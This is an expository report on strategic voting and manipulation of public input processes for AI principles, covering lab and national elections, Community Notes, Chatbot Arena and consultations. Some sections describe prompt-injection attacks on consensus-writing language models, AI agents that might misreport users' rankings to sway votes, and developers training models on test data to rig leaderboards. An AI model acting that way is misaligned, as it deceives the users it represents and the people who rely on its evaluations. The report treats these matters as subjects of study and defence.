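Gibbard's theorem implies that voters will sometimes be able to get a better result from a strategic ballot than from a sincere one. To find out how often people vote strategically when it would help them, researchers need to know what each voter really wants, which they can't learn from the ballot alone. In laboratory experiments, they control these preferences by paying participants according to who wins. In real elections, they have to infer them, for example from a survey or a second vote.

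### Elections in the laboratory

In *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010) ran elections with 734 people in Paris, Lille and Montreal, most or all of them students. Groups of 21 or about 63 voters chose among five candidates at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each voter drew a position on the line and stood to earn 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus her distance from the winner. Each group voted four times in a row under the same rule and saw the results each time, but its members couldn't talk to one another.

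A voter at 20 in a plurality election would earn 19 if the candidate at 19 won, but the candidates at the two ends never won these elections. If the real contest is between the candidates at 6 and 10, she should vote for the one at 10, who would earn her 10 instead of 6.

Participants learned to do this quickly. In the first plurality election of a series, 69% of votes were sincere, and by the fourth only 45% were. Many of the sincere voters had no reason to vote any other way, so the researchers also looked only at votes where the sincere choice and the best strategic choice differed. These were 22–24% of plurality votes, and voters made the strategic choice in 71–78% of them. (Both figures are ranges because one of the paper's printed counts doesn't match its percentage.)

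The researchers also tested a two-round system, in which the top two candidates go on to a runoff. First-round opportunities to vote strategically were rarer, at 5% of votes, and voters took only 38% of them.

| Voter's position | Openings taken, plurality | Openings taken, two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near an end (0–3 or 17–20) | 80% | 74% |
| In between (4–7 or 13–16) | 54% | 19% |
| Near the centre (8–12) | 50% | 54% |

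The 19% comes from voters who faced a harder calculation. A voter at 7 earns 19 if the candidate at 6 wins, 17 if the one at 10 wins and 13 if the one at 14 wins. The candidate at 10 would win any runoff he or she reached, so the voter would earn 17. A runoff between the other two would be a coin toss, worth 16 on average. The voter should therefore choose her second choice in the first round, even if her favourite is doing well, but few people did.

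Under approval voting, the best strategy is simply to approve everyone you like better than the likely winner. This rule correctly predicted 87% of voters' decisions about whether to approve a candidate. Under instant runoff, the best strategy is so complicated that Van der Straeten and colleagues didn't try to calculate it, and voters ranked about 91% of pairs of candidates sincerely. The researchers conclude that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple, and otherwise use rules of thumb or vote sincerely.

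The agree-or-disagree votes of 2023 looked more like approval ballots than rankings, but they filled 95 places instead of one. *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2019) describes an experiment on a small version of this problem, in which 66 people voted in elections with two winners and 63 in elections with three. In one scenario with three winners, candidates C and D already have four votes each, while A, B and E have one each. The participant gets 0.05 if A wins, 0.10 if B wins, 0.25 if E wins and nothing for C or D. Ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet.

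| Her ballot | Third winner | Her gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and E (everyone she likes) | A | 0.05 |
| B and E | B | 0.10 |
| E only | E | 0.25 |

The researchers expected most people to use a rule of thumb, such as approving only their one or two favourites, instead of working out the best ballot. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) describes a related online experiment with 104 people, in which up to three of the other ballots were missing when the subject voted.

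The rule of thumb matters for AI constitutions because participants need little knowledge to use it. A participant who knows only that places are limited can agree with just the few statements she cares about most.

### Estimates from real elections

*Who votes more strategically?* (Eggers and Vivyan, 2019) used surveys of 24,923 people about the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. Respondents had rated each party from 0 to 10. Eggers and Vivyan estimated how likely each pair of candidates was to tie in each constituency, and worked out whether each respondent could expect a better-rated winner by voting for someone other than their favourite. About a third (8,066) could, and 38.7% of those voted for the candidate, other than their favourite, who offered the best expected result. Among the rest, who had no such reason to abandon their favourite, 3.5% did the same. Where the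 incentive was strongest, about half of voters did.

Germany's electoral system lets researchers estimate strategic voting without surveys. Each voter casts a list vote for a party, which mostly determines its share of seats, and a candidate vote, which helps elect a local member by plurality. Nearly every voter does best to give the list vote to the party she prefers, but a candidate vote for someone with no chance of winning is wasted. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, compared the two votes in the 2005 and 2009 elections using precinct results, which covered almost 89,000 precincts in 2009. For every 100 extra list votes a party received in a precinct, its local candidate received only about 65 extra candidate votes if that candidate had no chance of winning. Spenkuch infers that about 35% of voters desert a favourite who can't win.

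Two further findings suggest that these voters were thinking about the result. They were about three times as likely to abandon their favourite if a candidate from an allied party still had a chance, and they did so more often in elections considered critical. The second finding supports the suspicion that a binding vote on an AI constitution would draw more strategic ballots than the advisory exercises held so far.

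Spenkuch also studied a 2005 German by-election held after a candidate died. Because of a flaw in the seat formula, the Christian Democratic Union could gain a seat by getting fewer votes. Voters already knew the results everywhere else. Enough of them abstained or voted for another party that the Christian Democrats won the extra seat. He estimates that at least 9% of voters acted strategically.

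In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimate that 63.4% to 84.9% of Japanese voters were strategic, meaning that they chose as though their vote would decide the result, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. The second figure is much smaller because a strategic voter still votes for her favourite whenever that candidate is competitive.

An earlier version, Kawai and Watanabe (2010), explains how they distinguish sincere from strategic voters. Two towns might have similar, liberal populations but be in different districts, one liberal and one conservative. If everyone voted sincerely, the towns would vote alike. If many voters were strategic, the town in the conservative district would give more votes to a centrist, because the liberal candidate there would have little chance.

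| Setting | Who had an opening | How many voted strategically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory, plurality | 22–24% of votes | 71–78% of those |
| Laboratory, two rounds | 5% of votes | 38% of those |
| Britain | 32% of respondents | 39% of those |
| Germany | Voters whose favourite couldn't win | About 35% of those |
| Japan | Not counted directly | 63–85% were strategic, but only 1.4–4.2% deserted their favourite |

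Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from dividing by different totals. The 3,124 British respondents who used an opportunity to vote strategically were 39% of those who had one, but 12.5% of the whole sample. Earlier studies mostly reported the share of the whole sample, which Kawai and Watanabe put at 3% to 17%.

The methods also have different weaknesses. Surveys rely on people to report their votes and preferences accurately, and Spenkuch cites evidence that changing a survey's design can change the estimate by a factor of seven. His method uses real votes but assumes that list votes reveal which candidates people prefer. The Japanese estimate depends on a model that divides voters into sincere and strategic types, but *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) found that German voters can't be neatly sorted this way. The laboratory figures are probably highest because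 participants knew exactly what each result was worth to them, voted in small groups and could try again after seeing the result.

Eggers and Vivyan found that older and richer British voters were more likely to vote strategically when it could benefit them, while education made little difference. If the same happened in a public input process, older and richer people could still have more influence even on a panel that matched the population by age and income.

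### Why people vote sincerely

Eggers and Vivyan describe the choice with a simple inequality. A voter casts an insincere vote if

τ > b + ε,

where τ is the expected improvement in the result, b is the value she places on voting for her favourite, and ε is the amount by which she underestimates τ. People may therefore vote sincerely because they have little to gain, because they don't see the opening, or because they value a sincere vote for its own sake. These explanations carry different weight in a panel of about a thousand people voting on hundreds of statements.

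**A tiny chance of being decisive** is a strong explanation in a national election. In the British sample, no voter could expect to raise her rating of the winner by more than about 0.0008 points out of 10. The explanation is much weaker in a panel. With the average numbers of votes used earlier, a statement at the 2023 cutoff would have fallen below the median score after two more "Disagree" votes in the smaller opinion group, or three in the larger one. So many statements had similar scores that a single vote could well have decided whether one of them made the list.

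But the 2023 list was only for an experimental model, so a participant was very unlikely to change the chatbot she used, even though she had a fair chance of changing the text. A binding vote would remove most of this protection against strategic voting.

A participant in 2023 would have lacked the information to vote strategically with precision. She would have had to predict the cutoff, her opinion group and other people's votes on statements she might never see, and to guess whether those people were voting strategically too. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (2017) gives an example in which either of two voters can improve the result by misreporting, but if both do it, the option they like least wins.

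So this explanation holds in a panel, at least for elaborate strategies. It gives little reason to expect people to avoid the crude strategy of agreeing only with their top priorities. It would also be weaker if organisers published scores or ran the panel repeatedly. According to *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018), laboratory studies have found more strategic voting when people know more about others' preferences and actions.

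**Dislike of lying.** A dislike of lying may restrain people more in a panel than in an election, because marking "Disagree" on a statement one agrees with is a lie, while voting for a second choice under plurality isn't. The laboratory elections don't settle this. Under approval voting, people could follow the best strategy without ever approving a candidate over one they preferred, and they almost always did. Under instant runoff, they were mostly honest, but perhaps only because they couldn't work out a useful lie.

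The wish to express a view probably matters more in a panel than in any election. Participants can answer each statement separately and write their own, and they know researchers will read the results. But a person who wants to be heard may exaggerate. Spenkuch's 2018 study also found that neither the theory that people vote to affect the result nor the theory that they vote to express themselves could explain the main patterns in the German data.

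In a single advisory panel, low stakes, poor information and the wish to be heard all favour sincere answers. In a binding annual vote, participants would have more to gain and more chances to learn. Organisers would then have to rely mainly on people's honesty and their wish to express themselves, the two explanations for sincere voting that have the least evidence.

### Language models as voters

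People increasingly use language models to advise them and act for them, and a model could cast their votes too. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure whether models vote strategically. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model gets a preference ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule, and must return a ballot.

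A separate program tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, and finds the best result available. This shows whether the model missed a chance to gain by voting insincerely, took it, or cast an insincere ballot that didn't help. Because exactly half the elections contain such a chance, the benchmark can't measure how often these chances occur, but it can detect models that misreport their preferences when they have nothing to gain.

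The paper doesn't report results for any language model. It gives the design and some baselines for comparison, including how often a ballot chosen at random would improve the result when an opening exists:

| Voting rule | Random ballots that improve the result | Average gain from the best ballot, in places on the voter's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 26.9% | 1.32 |
| Borda count | 12.8% | 1.32 |
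| Approval | 18.7% | 1.10 |
| Instant runoff | 29.9% | 1.32 |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 21.7% | 1.25 |

The percentages mostly reflect how many different ballots have the same effect, so they don't show that instant runoff is the easiest rule to manipulate. Under plurality, only the first option on a ranking counts, so a random ranking of three, four or five options puts the right one first about 26% of the time on average. Under the Borda count, every position matters, so fewer rankings work.

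A study of other AI systems suggests the opposite. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarise work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information about other voters. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was comparatively hard. Because the networks were trained to manipulate, their success shows that software can learn to find opportunities to vote strategically, but not whether a general-purpose assistant would use them.

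The benchmark's instructions may also make that question hard to answer. One version tells the model to vote according to its true preferences, and another reminds it that honest voting is important. The other two ask it to get the best possible winner, and one of these describes it as an expert in voting theory. None simply gives the model a user's preferences and asks for a vote, as most users presumably would. The benchmark also limits answers to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work through the possibilities.

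### AI representatives

Habermolt, a public website, already lets AI agents take part in discussions for absent users (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for her, propose group statements and rank those that other agents propose. The site uses the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does, to pick the winning statement. At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

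The opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after an interview, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own tendencies may be replacing what the agent knows about its user.

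Of the 91 users who had submitted such an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one, despite weekly emails inviting them to review their agent's work.

Low and colleagues worried that agents would write statements to win rather than to represent their users. In ten discussions, they compared the site's method with nine alternatives, including some in which a central model wrote the candidate statements. Two language-model judges rated the site's statements the most representative. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of the winning statements, but the researchers didn't test whether any agent misreported its user's ranking to help a statement win.

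The usual explanations of sincere voting change when software casts the vote:

- A person may not bother to look for an opening that is unlikely to matter, but software can look for one at almost no cost. If many agents run on the same model, one change to their instructions could also change many ballots at once. They would then act as a coalition, which the Borda count, for example, resists much less well than a lone voter.
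- Habermolt's agents can read every opinion in a discussion, so they know far more about other participants than a person clicking through statements does.
- A person's dislike of lying no longer protects the vote directly. Whether an agent misreports depends on its training and on the instructions it gets from the site or the user. Some users connect agents they run themselves, which the site can't fully control.
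- A user who never sees her agent's ranking gets little satisfaction from expressing a view through it. If she rarely checks, she also won't notice a ranking that misrepresents her.

AI representatives need not be less honest than people. A developer could train them to report rankings faithfully and test them on thousands of elections, which it can't do with human voters. But the developer would have to choose to do this, and a user might prefer an agent that votes strategically to get her better results.

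### Text written to steer a consensus

When a language model turns opinions into a group statement, a participant can misstate her view, but she can also write text meant to make the model disregard other people's views. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*. A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as material to read.

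They used opinions that British participants had written for the Habermas Machine trials, in groups of three to six. For 62 yes-or-no policy questions, they replaced one opinion in a group with an attack, in up to 80 variants. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) then wrote consensus statements with and without the attack. An attack succeeded if it changed whether the statement agreed with the policy, disagreed with it or took no clear side.

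All three models were vulnerable, most of all when the group's opinions were evenly balanced. Attacks phrased as orders, or as claims that the group could never agree, tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, but the differences between styles were uncertain.

The researchers then built a defence in three stages. A detector removed suspicious opinions, another model reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, and further training taught the consensus model to follow the balance of positions. The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged none of the genuine opinions. The defence worked well when a group clearly leaned one way, and its remaining errors in those cases mostly made the statement ambiguous instead of reversing it.

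The defended model still often reported a clear position when a group was evenly divided. Even without an attack, it changed its verdict in more than half of the cases where a group leaned moderately against a policy. Reducing opinions to short summaries may also lose nuance.

The researchers made these attacks themselves, so the study shows what one participant could do, not how often participants try. It covers small models and attacks that a human could read and recognise, and gives little indication of how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond. Still, such an attack is more serious than an ordinary strategic ballot, which counts only once, because a successful injection changes how the software counts everyone else's opinion.

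### The missing experiment

None of these studies asked people or AI agents to vote on an AI constitution. The laboratory elections had five candidates, and the national elections chose politicians. None of the studies involved participatory budgeting (in which residents vote on how to spend public money) or online ratings, although both are more like voting on a long list of principles than a parliamentary election is. None used a score that depends on opinion groups, and none asked people to vote on rules for an assistant they would go on using.

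A developer could test this by recruiting a panel and asking members privately what they think of each statement, promising that their answers won't affect the result. It could then split the panel at random and hold a separate vote in each half, so that it could truthfully tell one half that the winning principles will govern their own assistant for a year and the other half that their vote is advisory. Within each half, it could show some members the scoring rule and the current scores. If members in the binding vote departed further from their private answers than members in the advisory vote, the stakes would be the likely cause. Comparing members of the same half who did and didn't see the scoring information would show how much it adds to the departure.

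## Manipulation found in deployed rating and consensus systems

Gibbard's theorem concerns one voter choosing one ballot, so it doesn't cover a voter who opens five accounts, a campaign that tells a thousand supporters how to vote, or an organiser who words a question to get a particular answer.

Baum (2024) offers a broader classification in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He counts as manipulation any action that alters society's aggregate values to suit the person acting. To make an AI system follow those values, someone has to decide who counts ("standing"), how to find out what each person values ("measurement") and how to combine the answers ("aggregation"). A manipulator can influence each of these by designing the process or by acting within one that someone else designed. The table applies his scheme to a public vote on AI principles.

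| | By designing the process | By acting within it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | Inviting mainly likely allies | False-name voting |
| Measurement | Loaded wording | Strategic ballots, alone or in coordinated groups; changing people's values |
| Aggregation | Picking the scoring rule or cutoff that favours one's own side | Near-duplicate statements |

Baum leaves the last cell empty because he treats any change to how votes are combined as a change of design. But when participants write the statements, they can affect the count by adding near-duplicates. Gibbard's theorem covers only one thing in the table, the strategic ballot that one voter casts alone.

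Loaded wording can change a result even if everyone votes sincerely. "The assistant should trust adults with specific medical information" and "The assistant should give medical advice without a doctor's supervision" describe much the same rule, but the first would probably win more support. Baum adds that an organiser can similarly change the result by leaving options off the ballot.

Disinformation and propaganda can change people's values, but so can teaching and honest argument, which Baum welcomes. He also regards the campaign for women's suffrage as a good manipulation, since it gave standing to people who should have had it. Organisers therefore need an ethical standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones. Baum argues that they can't take this standard from the vote, because the standard affects the result.

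### Extra accounts and duplicate options

A procedure is false-name-proof if nobody can benefit by taking part several times under different accounts. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this matters for a vote over the internet but not for a faculty meeting where everyone can see the raised hands.

A strategyproof rule is not always false-name-proof. Suppose three people choose a level of caution from 0 to 10 by the median rule, and their favourites are 3, 6 and 6. The first voter can't improve on the result of 6 by misreporting her favourite. But if she opens two more accounts and reports 3 from each, the reports become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3.

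A yes-or-no vote has the same weakness. Unless the quota is one vote or unanimity, which are both impractical, someone with enough accounts can pass a principle alone. Organisers of an online vote therefore have to prevent false accounts by some means other than the quota.

Duplicate options can change a result even when each person votes once. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a group is choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, and 52% prefer the Chinese one. Someone then points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and argues that these are separate options. Nobody cares much about the floor, but under plurality voting the majority splits:

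| Option | Share of votes before the split | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese restaurant | 52% | 26% for each floor |
| Indian restaurant | 48% | 48% |

The Indian restaurant now wins. The two floors are clones, meaning that every voter ranks them the same way relative to any other option. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a clone never changes whether an option outside the set of clones wins, or which one does.

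A manipulator would want to split a rival option under plurality, but would do better to duplicate her own under the Borda count. Suppose 100 people rank the Chinese restaurant and the two floors of the Indian restaurant as three separate options, and everyone slightly prefers the Indian restaurant's ground floor to its upper floor. The Chinese restaurant gets two points from each of its 52 supporters, for a total of 104. The Indian ground floor gets two points from each of the other 48 voters and one from each of the 52, for a total of 148, so the minority's choice wins. Conitzer and colleagues consider independence of clones important for chatbots because two candidate replies may often be nearly the same.

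In Anthropic's 2023 vote, participants could agree with as many statements as they liked, so a near-duplicate didn't split the vote as it would under plurality. But if the researchers hadn't merged similar statements, a near-duplicate could have won a second place on the list and doubled the idea's weight in training. Near-duplicates could also influence the opinion groups, because the software compares people's votes across all statements. Ten statements about free speech would affect the groups more than one would.

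### Manufactured agreement on Community Notes

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Users write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, so the scoring has much the same aim as the group-informed consensus used in 2023. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems.

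Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, examined how easily a coordinated group could fake such agreement. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The scoring algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ,

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the user is, fᵤ is the user's position on a single scale of opinion, and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The scale usually corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score, and X displays the note if this exceeds about 0.40.

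If each rating of a note is plotted against the rater's position, the score is the height of the best-fitting straight line at the centre of the position scale, setting aside the average rating and the raters' generosity. The line is flat and high when both camps like the note, but when one camp loves it and the other hates it, the line is steep and its height at the centre is only middling.

X's software infers users' political positions from their past ratings, so an attacker can set each account's position by choosing what it rates and how. First, the attacker's accounts rate existing notes so that some accounts appear to belong to one camp and some to the other. Then they all rate the target note as helpful, and the software wrongly treats this as agreement between the camps.

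X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Selvam and colleagues used this data to train a small model that predicts from a note's text how the algorithm will place it. The prediction indicates how an account should rate new notes to reach a target position. In a simulation, they gave 100 accounts target positions from −0.5 to 0.5 and had each rate 100 notes. The accounts ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

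The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the threshold. The data covered 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings, from January 2021 to January 2025. They tested notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could lift over the threshold:

| Note's score before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
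| --- | --- | --- |
| Below −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

In the study's headline result, an attacker could promote up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes, assuming the attacker's accounts could take any position in the range that real raters occupy. For the positions that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. In both cases, the worst notes could not be promoted, and the most vulnerable notes were those already close to the threshold.

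The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose all the raters so far sit at −0.5 and rate the note 1, and then someone at −1 rates it 0. A line through these points would reach 2 at the centre. The real algorithm penalises extreme values, so the effect is smaller, but the score can still rise. A participant who sincerely opposes a note might therefore help it.

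Attacking one note with ten accounts, each casting one rating, would cost about $30.50. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an account costs $3 a month, mostly for the phone number that X requires, and that a rating costs about 5 cents.

These results apply to the core of the algorithm, and X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that is displayed also attracts more ratings, which may cause it to be hidden again. All the experiments were simulations that didn't affect the live system. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company that runs it, so they had better access than outsiders but also a reason to present the system favourably.

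Polis also groups people by their votes, so a participant trying to imitate the smaller group in 2023 would have had to act much like the simulated accounts, but without years of public data to learn from. A developer that held a vote every year and published the ballots would gradually supply that data.

### Rigging AI leaderboards

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking, which developers value as advertising.

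To rig the ranking, an attacker has to recognise the models behind the answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that simple software can do this from word counts alone, with over 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. The attacker then votes for the target model whenever it appears. The researchers simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes:

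| Change in the target's rank | Rigged votes | Prompts sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th (last) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Attackers need far more prompts than votes because the target appears in only a small share of the comparisons.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to raise a target model's rank by also rigging votes in comparisons that don't include it. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. If the target has often beaten Model A, for example, a vote for A against some other model raises A's score, and the target's rises with it. This violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, because the order of two models depends on votes about others. With 20,000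 rigged votes, adding these comparisons raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for rigging only comparisons that included the target. Models rose five or six places even in a test where the target never appeared, and a few hundred votes were enough to improve some rankings.

Min and colleagues also tested defences. Suspending anyone who gave the same answer 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack. A statistical test could identify accounts with unusual voting patterns, but attackers could mostly avoid detection by casting around a fifth of their votes normally, which reduced their gain by less than 15%. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted strong past results, but the best attacks still gained six or seven places. This filter would also discard the honest vote of anyone who thought a weak model had given the better answer.

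Developers can also cheat on leaderboards where no people vote. Many of these combine a model's scores on a set of tests, and a developer can raise a score by training the model on the test's questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat each test as a voter and the models as candidates. Training on a test is then like bribing a voter to move one candidate up. They calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place:

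| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Head-to-head majorities | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

The figures are medians over all the models. They assume that training on a test produces a perfect score on it and doesn't affect scores on the others, which makes cheating look easier than it probably is. When the leaderboard uses the average score, a developer can gain a lot by training on a few tests where the model did badly. No single test can help that much when the leaderboard uses the share of rivals beaten.

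Without ties, the last of these rules gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which coalitions manipulated easily in Durand's work. The results are compatible because a coalition can push a strong rival to the bottom of its members' ballots, while a developer who trains on a test can only move its own model up. An organiser therefore has to know which attack to expect before choosing a rule. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count, but they calculated exact answers for both leaderboards.

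### What people have been seen to do

The clearest recorded cases of large-scale manipulation are cruder than these simulated attacks. In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes, and received 118,756 responses. The health department attributed 90,835 of these, or 76%, to bots, according to a study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore in *Tobacco Control*, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Over 99.9% of the flagged responses opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting them would have changed the headline result, but the department excluded them and the ban went ahead. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the researchers believe this was the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public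 health consultation.

None of the flagged responses contained written text, and all but two answered only three questions. An ordinary script could have produced them, although news reports called the senders AI bots. This pattern made the responses easy to detect, and a sender who used a language model to write varied comments would be harder to catch. Maani and Gilmore couldn't find out who sent the responses or check the department's classification.

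A larger case occurred in the United States in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission sought public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports the New York Attorney General's finding that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for millions of them.

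Fake public comments can be hard to identify because their text doesn't show whether a real person approved them. In June 2025, an air pollution authority in Southern California voted 7 to 5 against a plan to phase out gas appliances, after more than 20,000 comments opposing it arrived through a single company. GovTech describes the company, CiviClick, as a platform that uses AI to generate messages for advocacy campaigns. Canary Media reports that environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was faked. If real people approved the messages, this was a coordinated campaign, which is legitimate in most democracies; otherwise it was false-name voting.

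There is less evidence of deliberate attacks on the rating systems. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* includes a statement from Chatbot Arena that, as of January 2025, it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard with hostile votes. A careful attack might have gone unnoticed, because rigged votes can look normal. Gordienko and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues as a detailed account of systematic gaming of the site's ratings. They add that researchers have documented cases of leading models being trained on test data, but that the extent is hard to establish because developers keep their training data secret.

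Community Notes shows clear signs of partisan rating. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites evidence that contributors disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. It also cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that ratings become polarised after X displays a note. But ratings alone don't show whether users who rate down the other side's notes sincerely find them unhelpful or are trying to remove notes they know are accurate.

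A few people can also have a large influence without misreporting anything. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran the public version of the algorithm on data from 2021 to 2025, leaving out small numbers of very active users (at most about one rater in 13,000), and the results changed. X lets people rate as many notes as they like, so these users break no rule. A public input process could limit such influence by giving everyone the same number of votes.

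### Turnout on Polis

None of these incidents involved a public vote on an AI system's principles. Baum wrote in 2024 that AI systems based on aggregated public values were uncommon and mainly for research, so until then there had been little to gain by attacking one. The British consultation may be a better guide to what would happen if the result mattered to an industry.

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, acknowledges in *Gaming Polis* that people could game the platform in several ways, but says that many of these would be trivial to detect in the data and that most organisations needn't worry. It doesn't describe the methods, to avoid speeding up an arms race, but offers to discuss bots and targeted attacks with large organisations that are concerned.

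The page also argues that a mass turnout from one opinion camp isn't gaming. Organisers may know less about the camp than they think, and its members may never have had a chance to respond to other people's views. This is a good argument when the aim is to learn what people think. Polis separates participants into groups, so a large camp shows up as a large group and needn't obscure the others.

The argument is weaker when the scores decide which principles go into a constitution. If thousands of members of one professional association joined and voted alike on medical questions, they might form a separate opinion group with a veto over principles about health advice. Each would be a real person with a sincere opinion, but that wouldn't settle whether the group should have a veto, which depends on who should have a say and how their votes should be combined.

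### Defences and the organiser's power

Random selection makes extra accounts much less useful. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 participants at random from a million registered users. An attacker would need to control 10,000 of the registered accounts to expect ten places on the panel. At Selvam and colleagues' estimated price for X accounts, these would cost $30,000 for a month. A campaign that persuades 1% of the real users would also get about ten places, and random selection doesn't prevent this.

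X uses a milder version that lets everyone keep rating. Its software recalculates each note's score using only the ratings that X requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues estimate that asking 1% of users for ratings would multiply the cost of an attack by about 100. A developer could similarly hold an open vote and compare the result with a random panel's. But a large honest turnout by one camp would trigger the same warning as an attack, so the check would penalise participation that the Polis maintainers value.

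The organiser of a random panel decides whom to draw from, whom to screen out and whether to repeat a draw. In 2023 the researchers had a sensible reason to exclude people unfamiliar with generative AI, but the choice still affected whose views counted. A developer could limit this power by fixing the eligibility rules in advance and holding the draw in public.

**Identity checks** make false accounts more expensive. Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter checks also exclude legitimate contributors, and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* notes that people may behave differently once they have to log in. Baum lists voter identification among the rules that politicians have tended to judge by whether they help their own side. A developer that checks identities might also learn how each user voted, unless someone else runs the checks. Identity checks also don't stop real people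 from coordinating or selling their votes.

**Moderation** can remove duplicates and loaded wording before the vote, but it gives moderators control over the ballot. In 2023, moderators removed about three quarters of the statements. Removing suspicious responses after the vote may be more dangerous. In the British case, the health department discarded responses, almost all of which opposed restrictions that the government later imposed. The department's explanation is plausible because the answers were so uniform, but outsiders could not check it. A consultation is only advisory, so wrongly discarding responses need not have changed the decision. In a binding vote, anyone who could discard three quarters of the ballots would effectively choose the result.

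**Hidden tallies** deprive attackers of information. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* suggests going further by publishing a slightly false ranking. An attacker who wants to look normal will copy the public ranking when voting on models she doesn't care about, and her agreement with its errors will expose her. Adding more noise to the ranking catches more attackers but makes it less useful to everyone else. Hiding the map in a Polis vote has a similar trade-off, because the map helps honest participants as well as manipulators. If only the organiser can see the tally, nobody else can check the count.

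Baum warns that designers can choose whichever ethically defensible method is most likely to give them the result they want. A developer could reduce suspicion of this by publishing its sampling plan, moderation rules and cutoff before the vote, and the anonymous ballots afterwards. X's openness let outside researchers find a weakness and help fix it, though the same openness would also have helped an attacker.

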